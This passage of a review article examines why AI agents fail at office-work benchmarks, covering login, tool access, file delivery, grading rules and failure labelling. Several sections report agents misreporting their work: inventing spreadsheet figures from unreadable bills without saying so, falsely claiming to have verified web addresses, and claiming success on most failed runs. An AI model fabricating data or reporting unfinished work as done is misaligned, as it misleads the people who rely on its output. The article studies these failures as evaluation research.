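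The drop in score from the steps to the final package is an imprecise measure of this problem, because the final grade adds new requirements, reuses only 1,150 of the 3,828 criteria for the steps, and can fall to zero because of a single fatal fault. Depending on the system, average scores ranged from 38.1 to 65.7 for the quality of individual files, 50.9 to 73.0 for agreement between files, and 56.1 to 74.3 for the package as a whole. Faults inside single files were therefore a larger problem than contradictions between files, though an outdated number can be both. Liu and colleagues also point out that files can agree because they all repeat the same wrong value.

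The drop still matters to anyone who approves an agent's work step by step. On the due diligence project, Claude Opus 5 averaged 88.4 on the steps but scored 54.6 on the final package. A manager who had checked each step as it arrived would have expected a much better result.

Agents can also repair earlier mistakes. In a forensic accounting project, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second step because it didn't submit a required workbook of transactions. During the third step, it noticed the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, so that its later analysis could refer to it. Its final package scored 84.1, the best on that project.

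With only 11 projects, the ranking of the top two systems could easily change. Experts agreed with the AI judge on 93% of 478 decisions, but all of those decisions were about packages from one system, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three projects.

### Invented data after a failed step

Agents also sometimes make up a number because they can't get the real one. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 human workers with four agent setups on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points lower than the humans'.

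An agent asked to copy data from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet had trouble reading the pictures. It made up plausible figures and put them in an Excel file without mentioning it, even in its own reasoning. Another agent had trouble extracting numbers from annual reports the user supplied, so it searched the web and used reports it found there. That may do no harm when the reports are public, but a company's October invoices aren't on the web, so anything the agent found there would be the wrong document.

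The agent probably could have read the bills. When Wang and colleagues gave it a description of how a person had done the task, it looked at the bills one at a time, copied the data from each and combined the results correctly. It had invented data when this slower method would have worked. The invented figures looked reasonable, so a person checking the spreadsheet might not have suspected anything.

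Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this behaviour if it rewards an agent for producing a file without checking the contents. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They studied 2025 agents that used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 64 runs are too few to show how often agents invent data. Agents using newer models also made up result files in Woo and colleagues' 2026 tests.

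Agents can invent checks as well as data. In STAGE-Claw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to audit the references in a report and claimed to have verified the web addresses, but its record of tool calls contained no sign of this. Such a claim can do more damage than a wrong entry because it may lead the reader to skip checking.

### Whether agents reopen what they wrote

An agent could catch many of these errors by reopening its file and comparing it with the sources. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, does this before and after training. They built 4,000 training tasks around real documents from the web. The model first learned to imitate how Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3,000 of the tasks, then practised on the other 1,000 by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with an AI judge scoring its files against a detailed checklist. The researchers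 tested each version on the 220 GDPval tasks, professional assignments that OpenAI researchers had collected.

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened and checked the file | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Wrote the file despite an unfixed error | 55.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Fixed numerical errors | 60.7% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Left placeholder text in the file | 12.5% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
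| Numbers traceable to a source | 31.2% | 34.6% | 38.8% |
| GDPval score | 32.4% | 45.3% | 51.0% |

Before training, the model almost never looked at its own file again, and when an error remained unfixed, it wrote the file anyway more than half the time. In one task, it had to report on tests of a material but couldn't find the measurements in the spreadsheet, so it used dummy evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, looked at the spreadsheet more closely but turned key measurements into empty values and delivered blank charts. The trained model also ran into errors, but it fixed them, calculated the values and checked the charts in the finished PDF.

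Most of the improvement in checking came from imitation, so even a small model can learn to check its work from careful examples. It is harder to tell how much checking helps, because training also taught the model to explore its files more. Tool-call steps per task rose from 7 to 33, and any of these changes could have raised the score.

The trained model checked almost every file but still scored only 51%, and its share of traceable numbers rose by less than eight points. The 61% of numbers that weren't traceable may include correct calculations. Still, such limited results after so much checking suggest that the model often checked whether a file existed and looked right, and less often whether its contents matched the sources. GPT-5 likewise inspected its own slides but left most of its PowerPoint errors in place.

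The right check depends on the error. After changing a record in a service, the agent has to read it back, as Microsoft advises when it tells builders to have agents verify the state before reporting success. That would have exposed both the empty booking field and the unchanged admin access. After correcting an amount, the agent has to search all its files for the old value. For data from scanned invoices, it has to look at the pictures again and compare them with the spreadsheet row by row, but it may misread the same digit twice. A program can instead add up each invoice's line items and flag any invoice whose sum doesn't match its total, which would catch many misread amounts and most carelessly invented figures.

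## How benchmarks treat login, tools and files

A benchmark can't measure failures at steps that testers do for the agent. Login can't stop the agent if testers connect every service before the run, and the test doesn't show whether a colleague could have opened a spreadsheet if testers collect it from the agent's own folder. The best published scores for office work range from about 4% to 98%, and much of that range comes from choices like these.

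### Login left out or supplied in advance

Shepard and Salimans (2026) left login out of *AutomationBench*. They work at Zapier, whose software links business applications, and they built imitations of 47 such applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. The imitations copy the real services' required fields and common error codes, so they can still refuse an agent's badly formed request. But "No authentication is mimicked", so a missing or expired token can't cause a refusal.

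Other tests connect the agent beforehand. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) describes how the test software for Toolathlon-GYM, whose tasks use applications on several MCP servers, sets up the service connections before starting the agent. Researchers can also avoid a service that is hard to reach. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared ways of giving agents tools, partly on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work. It used a version of the test's software from June 2026, before a financial data service that needs a paid key was added. This makes the experiment easier to repeat, but a company can't drop its accounting service because access is inconvenient.

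A test can also include login but leave out permissions. According to *WorkWorlds* (2026), every task in an APEX-Agents project draws on the same pool of files, with no separate view for each employee, so an agent can't fail by asking for a file that its user has no right to see. EnterpriseBench, the set of 500 tasks in *Can LLMs Help You at Work?*, can show that failure because it gives different employees access to different data.

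Two benchmarks from earlier sections require the agent to log in. SaaS-Bench supplies working passwords for software on the researchers' own servers. ClawBench has agents sign in or sign up on live websites, where access problems played a part in 38% to 50% of the sampled failures. A test with no login would record none of these failures.

### TheAgentCompany and its checkpoints

Live websites change and can block automated visitors, so many researchers run their own copies of business software. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this for an imaginary software company, with GitLab for code, Plane for project tracking, ownCloud for office files and RocketChat for messages. The agent has a browser, a terminal and a code editor, and can message colleagues played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 175 tasks include filling in part of a US tax form and preparing a code release. The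 environment resets for each task, so a mistake in one can't affect the next, whereas in a real accounting system it could.

Xu and colleagues divide each task into checkpoints worth different numbers of points. An agent's score is half the share of points it earns, plus another 50% if it passes every checkpoint. In one example, the agent had to move unfinished work to the next planning period, notify the people responsible, run a program on the company's code, upload a report to ownCloud and revise it after feedback. It did the first two steps, copied the code but couldn't run the program, and never uploaded a report. It earned 4 of 8 points, so its score was 25%.

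Checkpoints show where a task failed more precisely than a single pass-or-fail score does, but they don't show why. Here the agent got no points for the upload, although the problem began one step earlier.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks in 2025 and scored 39.3% on average. Under the scoring formula, those figures mean it earned about 48% of the points.

Many failures came from trouble reaching and using the software. Most models did badly on tasks that needed ownCloud or RocketChat. Agents in the OpenHands harness, which read pages as text, often couldn't close ownCloud's welcome pop-up. Agents in the OWL harness, which viewed pages as images, had less trouble with the pop-up but clicked on the wrong elements more often. One agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Xu and colleagues don't count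 how many runs failed in each way. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, since current models work almost without error in Excel, Word and PowerPoint on the web.

### Finding the right endpoint in AutomationBench

Agents in AutomationBench get two tools. One searches the documentation of about 500 endpoints and returns the five best matches, and the other sends requests. The agent works alone for up to 50 steps. Programs check the final records and messages, not the agent's account of what it did.

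Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which a user reports that the Meridian Corp deal has closed, and asks the agent to mark it as won and send the news to the right team. The customer database contains three deals with similar names. The exchange-rate sheet has an old rate and a new one, and the agent has to use the new one to convert €120,000 to $156,000. The rules on which team to notify are in an email that the request doesn't mention. Because the parent company has an open support case, the agent also has to notify a second team. The agent has to pass all six checks. Three require a change or a message, and three forbid messages to the wrong teams.

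In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. Scores on Zapier's leaderboard for early December are much higher. The best score in each business area ranges from 43% (human resources) to 68% (marketing and operations). These six best scores average 58%, so no single model can score above that overall.

Shepard and Salimans also tested how much of the difficulty came from finding tools. They gave models simpler tools based on Zapier's own, and then only the Zapier tools that the task needed.

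| What the agent had | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search across the applications' own endpoints | 9.6% | 1.5% |
| Zapier's simpler tools | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Only the Zapier tools that the task needed | 14.3% | 3.8% |

The simpler tools helped Gemini more than the shorter list did, while the shorter list helped Haiku more. Scores typically vary by up to a point between runs, so only the larger differences are meaningful. Gemini failed about 86% of the tasks even when it had exactly the right tools.

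Written hints helped far more. Shepard and Salimans wrote a hint sheet for each task to check that it was solvable. Each sheet named the endpoints to call and gave clues about the arguments without stating their values. With these hints, small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. Like the experts' plans in the ServiceNow study, the hints help with both planning and tool use. But Haiku scored only 3.8% with the right tools and no hints, so most of the gain must come from knowing what to do with the tools.

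The failures that Shepard and Salimans describe fit this explanation. Agents gave up after a general search found nothing, or assumed data was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. They also processed part of a list and reported the whole list as done. Opus 4.7 claimed success in 72% of its failed runs, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

Some failures depend on how strict the grading is, because the checks look for exact text. In one task, the agent has to announce a fire drill checklist in a chat channel, and its message must contain "Due: 2026-02-18". A message with "due 18 February" instead would fail, even though it would suit a colleague just as well.

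### Messages, finished products and whole workdays

*APEX-Agents* supplies more files than most tests, but few of its tasks require the agent to return one. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had teams of professionals act out 33 projects in investment banking, consulting and law for 5 to 10 days each. The resulting emails, spreadsheets and documents, 166 files per project on average, became the setting for 480 tasks. In 422 of them the agent only has to reply with a message, such as a price-earnings ratio. In the other 58 it has to create or edit a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

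Scores were lower on file tasks than on message tasks, by 4.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.2% for GPT-5.2 and 5.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. File tasks make up only 12% of the benchmark, so if each of these models had done as well on files as on messages, its overall score would have risen by less than one percentage point. A test with only file tasks would give delivery much more weight.

A model first picks out which message or file to grade. An AI judge then grades each criterion separately, using the agent's output and a log of what changed. The judge agreed with experts on 736 of 747 decisions, so the grading is fairly reliable. But by picking out the message or file, the first model does some of the colleague's work, as in FDE-Bench.

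The agents also have to add tools as they work. They start with one tool for planning and a few for finding and adding others. About 200,000 of their calls, roughly one in six, add a tool. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many runs failed for lack of the right tool. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of single attempts.

Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, requires agents to produce finished work. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), it contains 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries, such as legal filings, financial models and designs for machine parts. Agents get no partial credit, and a missing file counts as a failure just as a wrong one does. The pass rate therefore can't show how many failures were due to delivery. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the highest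 pass rate in July 2026, at 26.2%. On the hardest assignments, it passed 8.6%, and the average across all systems was 2.6%.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests an agent over a whole nine-hour workday instead of on a single assignment. The agent works in one of 56 simulated companies, with nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. It handles routine duties and a project that it can't finish without colleagues in other departments. New events arrive during the day, and the rules are in a handbook of 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Programs check the business results, the timing and whether the agent did anything forbidden. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and breaks no prohibition.

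Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Because the test has only 56 days, the margin of error on the top score is wide, from about 57% to 80%. The solved days show that an agent can work through a full set of simulated business systems without failing because of an access problem. The pass rate doesn't separate unsolved days by cause, so a failed call and a forgotten duty count the same.

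### The benchmarks side by side

The table lists the best published score for each test. "Unclear" means the published descriptions don't specify whether the agent signs in itself.

| Benchmark | Who logs in | Services | What the agent delivers | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis office tasks | Unclear | Excel, Word and PowerPoint on the web | Edited Office files | Programs check the files, partial credit | 98%, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 |
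| MCP-Atlas | Testers, in advance | 36 real MCP servers | An answer | AI judge compares it with expected facts, pass at 75% | 82.2%, Muse Spark, 2026 |
| ORGWorld | Unclear | Nine simulated business systems | A day's duties and a project | Programs check results, timing and prohibited actions, no partial credit | 69.6%, Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
| AutomationBench | Nobody | 47 simulated applications | Records and messages | Programs check the end state, no partial credit | 43% to 68% by business area, mostly Gemini 4 models, December 2026 |
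| Remote Labor Index | Nobody, files come with the brief | None | Finished freelance project | People compare it with a freelancer's work | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Testers, in advance | Mock email, HR, IT support and others | Records | Programs check the end state, no partial credit | 37.4%, Claude Opus 4.5, March 2026 |
| ClawBench | The agent | 144 live websites | An order, booking or application, blocked at the last step | AI judge compares the run with a person's | 33.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 |
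| TheAgentCompany | Unclear | Four self-hosted applications | Files, records, code and messages | Checkpoints, full completion reported separately | 30.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Unclear | Varies with the job | Finished product | No partial credit | 26.2%, GPT-5.5, July 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Testers, through a gateway | Nine office applications | Mostly a message, sometimes a file | AI judge, every criterion must pass | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026 |
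| SaaS-Bench | The agent, with a supplied password | 23 self-hosted applications | Records and files | Weighted checkpoints, full completion reported separately | 3.8%, Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 |

The ranking of the tests is weak evidence of how hard they are, because the models' release dates span more than a year. No test in the table would fully cover the invoice task. The tests that clearly leave login to the agent don't check whether a colleague can open a file, and those that examine files in most detail usually collect them from the agent's own folder.

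### One model, several scores

Different scoring rules can give the same agent runs scores that differ by nearly a factor of three. Vidgen and colleagues ran each model eight times on every APEX-Agents task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the tasks on all eight attempts and 36.7% at least once, and it passed 24.0% of single attempts. On average it met 39.5% of a task's criteria.

AutomationBench scores have a similar spread. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides the checks into objectives, which the agent has to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions already met at the start that the agent must not break. Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives. It scored 48.6% on the main measure, which counts the objectives a model completes without breaking a guardrail. LLM Stats lists 17.4% for the same model, apparently under Zapier's stricter rule that every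 check must pass. The two runs may have differed in other ways, but one would expect a gap of this size from the rules alone.

Small error rates compound over checks just as they do over steps. If a task had 20 independent checks, an agent that passes 98% of checks would complete 67% of such tasks, and one that passes 90% would complete 12%. Failed checks cluster, as failed steps do, so actual completion rates fall less steeply. *ClawMark* has 100 tasks with about 15 checks each, and the strongest model it tested had a weighted score of 75.8. If the checks were independent, that score would mean completing under 2% of tasks, but the best completion rate was 20.0%.

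The same gap appears in software work. In *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), the two best models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving two models the full requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points but left the completion rate unchanged.

Partial credit can also reward an agent for doing nothing, as some EVOCOWORK graders did. In the Meridian task, an agent that did nothing would pass the three checks that forbid messages, and would get half marks if the score were a simple count of checks passed. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which reports a model's results on AutomationBench, removes this unearned credit. Average scores also depend on what the tester averages. For Workspace-Bench, a test of office files, *Object-Oriented Harness* reports a pooled score that counts every criterion equally, so a task with 40 criteria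 counts ten times as much as a task with four.

### Runs that break

Testers also have to decide how to score a run that ends before the task is finished. Vidgen and colleagues count any run of more than 250 steps as a failure, because agents that run that long are usually stuck in a loop. The rule rarely affects the best models but stops 29.8% of Kimi K2 Thinking's runs. Excluding those runs would raise its pass rate from 4.0% to 5.7%.

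*Occamy-1.0*, by contrast, repeats aborted or empty runs instead of scoring them as zero. This is fair when the tester's own computer crashed, but a run can also be empty because the agent failed to deliver its files. On live services, a run that stops because the service has logged the agent out could also look like an infrastructure fault. Repeating every such run until it works would remove from the results the failures that an office manager most needs to know about. The safest practice is to publish how many runs broke, and why, beside the score.

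A model's safety software can also interrupt a run. On Zapier's leaderboard, another model can take over when the first one refuses a step. In the entry for Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 handled about 40% of the tasks. The 31.4% score includes those tasks, but the published cost covers only Fable.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* warns that its APEX-Agents results don't match the public leaderboard, which uses maximal reasoning and newer server software. *AssetForge* (2026) and *Occamy-1.0* use AutomationBench's 600 public tasks, while its leaderboard uses a private set that Zapier made harder. A model that scores 30% on the public tasks may therefore be no better than one that scores 25% on the private set.

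Changes to the harness also affect scores. In TheAgentCompany, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24.0% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.3%, but Gemini ran on a newer version of OpenHands. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index was released. It notes that the newer models also had stronger software around them, so part of that rise comes from the harness. If a test includes simulated colleagues, they also have to stay the same. The ones in ORGWorld follow written scripts, while another test regenerates any reply that fails a check, according to *CoworkerBench* (2026).

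Even a well-controlled average can mislead a company choosing a model for a particular job. In April, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same score on AutomationBench, yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. Artificial Analysis (2026) reran the ServiceNow test and found that GPT-5.5 ranked third overall, first at customer service, and 20th of 28 models at tasks in the Teams chat app. Claude Fable 5.2 leads ORGWorld but isn't among the top two models in any business area on AutomationBench.

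The clearest way to measure the effect of one obstacle is to change only that obstacle. Shepard and Salimans gave the same models shorter tool lists, and Bechard and colleagues compared ways of doing the work by giving the same tasks to agents with MCP tools, a browser or a terminal. A similar experiment for login would run one model in one harness on the same tasks twice, once already signed in and once with only the account details an employee would have. The difference between the two completion rates would be the effect of having to log in. For file delivery, the second run would end only when a simulated colleague had opened the file from their own account.

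## How much failure these bottlenecks explain

Few researchers have measured the effect of login or file delivery by changing only that factor. Most of the evidence on why agents fail comes from people or AI models who read failed runs and label the causes. Access and delivery problems account for most of the labels in some collections of failures and hardly appear in others, depending on where the failures come from and what the labels mean.

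### Why causes are hard to assign

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) illustrates the problem with a failed tool call that could have three causes, which produce much the same symptom but need different repairs. The agent may have invented one of the arguments. The request may have been correct but the service unavailable. Or the service may have sent a malformed reply that the agent didn't check, in which case both contributed.

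A single mistake can also fit several labels. *Harness-Bench* (2026) describes two runs in which GPT Luna, in two harnesses, had to collect documents from participants. In both runs, the agent received a list showing that one participant had sent a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. In the Hermes harness, it downloaded only the résumé, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. In the Goose harness, it kept both documents. The Hermes agent later checked its files and found nothing wrong, because they were consistent with each other. A labeller could reasonably call the missed download a tool-use failure, an incomplete delivery or a factual error.

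Most failed runs contain more than one flaw. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used a list of 14 failure patterns to label 310 runs in which agents investigated faults in IT systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 patterns for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. The labels in STAGE-Claw also overlap. An engineer therefore can't work out from a label's frequency how many runs would succeed if that flaw were gone.

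Sebin and colleagues tried to separate harmful flaws from harmless ones by comparing failed runs with successful ones. Kimi K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs, so repetition alone can't explain its failures. Some repetition is also necessary, such as checking more than once whether a service has recovered. Gemini accepted poor evidence of success more often in failed runs than in successful ones. But a flaw that is more common in failed runs may be a result of the failure, since an agent that hasn't fixed the fault has no good evidence to find. The article lists this flaw both as fatal and as recoverable.

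Tool errors contributed to some failures in these runs, sometimes indirectly. About a quarter of Kimi K2's failed runs drifted away from the task, often because a tool returned a minor error and the agent began debugging its own scripts instead of investigating the fault. In an experiment with error messages, Xu and Wu also found that a failed call often makes a run fail only because of how the agent responds to it.

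Even careful labellers disagree about how to classify failures. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Li, Bahsoon and Chen's first attempts reached only 0.3 to 0.4. After they rewrote their definitions, a second person independently labelled 150 of the failures, and kappa for the type of failure was 0.65.

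### Research papers and GitHub disagree

Li, Bahsoon and Chen collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where they used 467 problem reports and proposed code changes from 229 software projects. They sorted all the failures into 65 types and recorded the stage of work and the ability involved in each.

| Failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service or tool failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
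| The agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Input had the wrong format | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| The agent planned badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| The agent misread what it perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Any failure while carrying out the plan | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The first five rows are types of failure, and the last is a stage that can include several types. Someone who read only the papers would conclude that agents mainly need to plan and reason better, while someone who read only GitHub would first try to improve the tools and services around the agents.

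Li and colleagues warn that the difference may reflect what people report rather than what goes wrong. An error from an outside service leaves a message that a developer can paste into a problem report, while a poor plan is harder to see and may go unreported. The difference remained when the researchers left out the ten largest projects, and when they kept only 22 papers that had tested agents built on language models. This suggests that a few busy projects or older kinds of agent don't explain the difference, but these checks can't remove a reporting bias.

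The search may also have favoured tool problems. The GitHub search used the terms "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash", which the literature search did not. The GitHub searches ended by August 2025, so the failures come from much weaker agents than today's.

In 771 of the GitHub failures, the agent was carrying out its plan when an action, such as a tool call, failed. These cases are especially relevant to access. Li and colleagues attribute 61% of them to something outside the agent and 39% to the agent. They inspected 50 cases and could see a fix in 17. Ten of the 17 had an outside cause, and all ten were fixed outside the agent. The other seven were agent problems, and four of those were fixed in the agent. A better model would probably not have solved most of the ten outside problems. None of the largest failure types is specific to login, though Li and colleagues suggest checking credentials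 when an outside service fails.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and groups their findings into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, work shared among agents, safety, and faulty measurement. According to the review, tool-calling errors came more from wrong arguments and function names than from misunderstanding the task. None of the clusters covers login or permissions.

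That is weak evidence that login rarely matters. Albayaydh and colleagues built the clusters from error categories already used in their sources, and a benchmark that connects the agent beforehand records no login errors. They also describe their work as a narrative synthesis, not a formal systematic review. Reviewing more benchmarks would not reveal login failures if those benchmarks also skip the login step.

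### Wrong answers on hard tasks

A larger study, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found that agents mostly failed because they got the work wrong. The study ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks using Harbor, software that puts different benchmarks into one format. An AI judge then labelled 6,028 runs by three leading models on hard tasks. For every model and harness, the dominant failures were wrong factual answers, faulty program logic, and code that passed the supplied tests but failed hidden ones. Missing files and syntax errors were only occasional.

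These results provide little evidence about login in office work. Most of the benchmarks cover programming, mathematics, science or general knowledge, and the tasks run in sandboxes. Harbor can also run TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company, but the researchers left it out for lack of time and computing power.

The labels also make delivery failures hard to count. The instructions told the judge to label a run "silent deliverable" if the agent produced no file but behaved as if it had finished, "plan over implementation" if it announced its next step and then stopped, and "agent timeout" if it ran out of time. Another label covered output saved in the wrong place, but the researchers merged it into "others" because the first group of human labellers never used it. Counting only the "silent deliverable" runs would therefore undercount missing work.

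The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the models under test. Its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.66 between two groups of people. It is probably accurate enough to show that wrong answers were far more common than syntax errors, but not to rank causes that occurred about equally often.

Some of the failures came from faults in the tests, not from the agents. To build a smaller set of 82 tasks, Shi and colleagues started with tasks on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of attempts. Human reviewers then rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. On four tasks, for example, the simulation never triggered an event that the grader required, and one agent kept going for 36 hours. On another, the grader accepted "0.304" but rejected "30.4 percentage points", although the instructions didn't ask for either form.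 Broken tasks tend to be among those that nobody can solve, so they probably make up a much smaller share of all tasks.

Missing work looks more important in the final 82 tasks, which nine models each attempted in two harnesses. Shi and colleagues sorted 1,259 failures into 453 timeouts without an answer (36%), 361 near misses and 445 answers that were far off.

Reducing timeouts helped surprisingly little. One of the two harnesses was Terminus-2, which gives an agent only a command line. The other was Codex for OpenAI's model, Gemini CLI for Google's, and Claude Code for the other seven. In a task-by-task comparison, switching from Terminus-2 to the second harness cut the timeout rate from 42% to 26%, but the average pass rate across the nine models rose only from 9.1% to 10.3%. It rose for the three best models, by 8.5 points for GPT-5.5, and fell for three of the others. Many of the agents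 that no longer ran out of time evidently finished with a wrong answer instead.

### Missing content in Workspace-Bench

Results for office files look similar at first. For *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built five simulated workspaces containing 20,476 files in total, for jobs such as logistics manager and researcher. In one task, an agent must compare sales, product and logistics data from nine files and write a market strategy. The team tested agents on 100 of the 388 tasks and graded each result against a list of criteria.

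The 15 main combinations of model and harness met between about 27% and 60% of the criteria. Twenty experts who could use agents as assistants met 80.7%. The experts got the same instructions and files, so a lack of access to the files can't explain the gap.

An AI judge sorted the failed criteria into five kinds of error. Most failures were missing content or faulty reasoning, and few were errors in format or in the way the agent worked. The fifth kind was broken constraints, such as a wrong file name or folder. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to find every relevant detail and combine information from different files.

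Their method makes a misplaced file less harmful than it would be in an office. It looks for the output at the path the agent names, then in a shared output folder, and finally among similarly named files anywhere in the workspace. An agent that saves its report in the wrong folder may fail the criterion about the folder, but the judge can still read the report, which a colleague might never find.

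Some failures labelled "missing content" may also be missing files. Tang and colleagues report results for 28 combinations of model and harness on each of five hard tasks. In 26 of these 140 results, the agent met none of the criteria. A quarter of the benchmark's criteria check basics such as file name, format and location, so many of the runs that scored zero probably left no usable file. On one task, for example, GLM-5.1 met 21 of 25 criteria in one harness and none in another.

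Those 26 results account for 584 of the 1,725 failed criteria on the five tasks, or about a third. A single missing report can be counted as 25 separate omissions. The five tasks are hand-picked and a score of zero could have another cause, so we can't infer the share for the whole benchmark from these figures. Still, when "missing content" dominates a chart of errors, a substantial amount of it can be failed delivery.

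### What full delivery would add

EvoCowork allows a more direct estimate because Liu and colleagues report both the average scores (*S*) and the share of tasks with a missing or empty file (*d*). If those tasks all score zero, the others average *S* / (1 − *d*). That would also be the overall score with full delivery, provided the undelivered tasks are no harder than the others.

Claude Sonnet 5 in the Claude Code harness scored 33.9 out of 100 and failed to deliver at least one file on 11.7% of tasks. With full delivery, it would have scored about 38.4 (33.9 / 0.883), recovering about 4.5 of the 66 points it lost, or 7%. Counting all the points on tasks with missing files gives a larger share, 11.7 of the 66 points, or 18%, because it assumes those tasks would have earned full marks if every file had been delivered.

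For GLM 5.3 in the OpenCode harness, the same calculation gives an implausibly high estimate. The model scored 25.0 and missed files on 55.2% of tasks, so the formula puts its score with full delivery at 55.9. In Claude Code, its best harness, it scored 42.3 and missed files on 11.7% of tasks, which gives only 47.8 with full delivery. The tasks GLM delivered in OpenCode were therefore probably easier than those where it missed files.

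The cross-office tasks support this explanation. In OpenCode, GLM delivered every file on only eight of the 60 tasks, and those eight averaged about 52 points if the rest scored zero. In Claude Code, it delivered the files on 57 tasks but averaged only about 32 points on those.

The difference between the two harnesses gives a more cautious estimate. Moving GLM from OpenCode to Claude Code cut the share of tasks with missing files by 43.5 percentage points and raised the score by 17.2 points, so each additional delivered task was worth about 40 points out of 100. At that rate, full delivery would have raised the OpenCode score to about 47 instead of 56. This estimate still attributes the whole gain to delivery, although the harnesses differed in other ways. Some spreadsheet graders also don't give exactly zero for missing work.

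The presentation tasks need no such assumptions, because Sonnet 5 in Claude Code delivered every required file on all 60 of them and still averaged only 37.3. It scored 97 on the 12 easiest tasks and 9 on the 12 hardest. On a briefing about Nvidia's finances, its slides had an editable table, but the gross margin was 64.0% instead of 64.6%, and the previous year's operating expenses were wrong.

Across all 240 tasks, the graders found a wrong fact or calculation in 52% of this agent's results. Wrong facts were also more common than missing files in nine of the eleven combinations of model and harness that Liu and colleagues examined. The exceptions were GLM in OpenCode and in OpenHands, where the model and harness worked badly together and delivery was the largest problem.

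### Experiments that change one thing

Experiments are better evidence than labels because an experimenter can remove a problem and run the task again, while a labeller has to guess whether the run would have succeeded without the problem. The table compares results from several earlier tests. The first four rows give the share of tasks completed, and the last two give average scores out of 100.

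| What changed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public set of MCP tools gave way to a terminal that could send any request | Four models | 33–39% | 73–79% |
| The agent got a specialist's plan | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17–22% | 33–57% |
| A search over all endpoints gave way to simpler tools, limited to those the task needed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | 14.3% |
| The same, for a smaller model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
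| The agent described calendar entries and notes instead of creating them | Two models | 60 | 65–67 |
| A different harness ran the office-file tasks | GLM 5.3 | 25.0 | 42.3 |

Better access produced the largest gain. Bechard and colleagues' MCP tools lacked some functions, such as placing an order. In AutomationBench, using fewer and simpler tools added less than five points.

Planning was the larger obstacle for agents that already had complete tools, as in the test with specialists' plans. The gain from fixing one problem depends on what else is wrong. For example, an agent that has no way to place an order and would also choose the wrong product will fail until both problems are fixed. The gains in the table come from different tasks, so they can't be added together.

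Shi and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each AI model and each harness raises or lowers the score, after allowing for the difficulty of each benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart and the best and worst harnesses were 0.087 apart, so the gap between models was 5.2 times as large.

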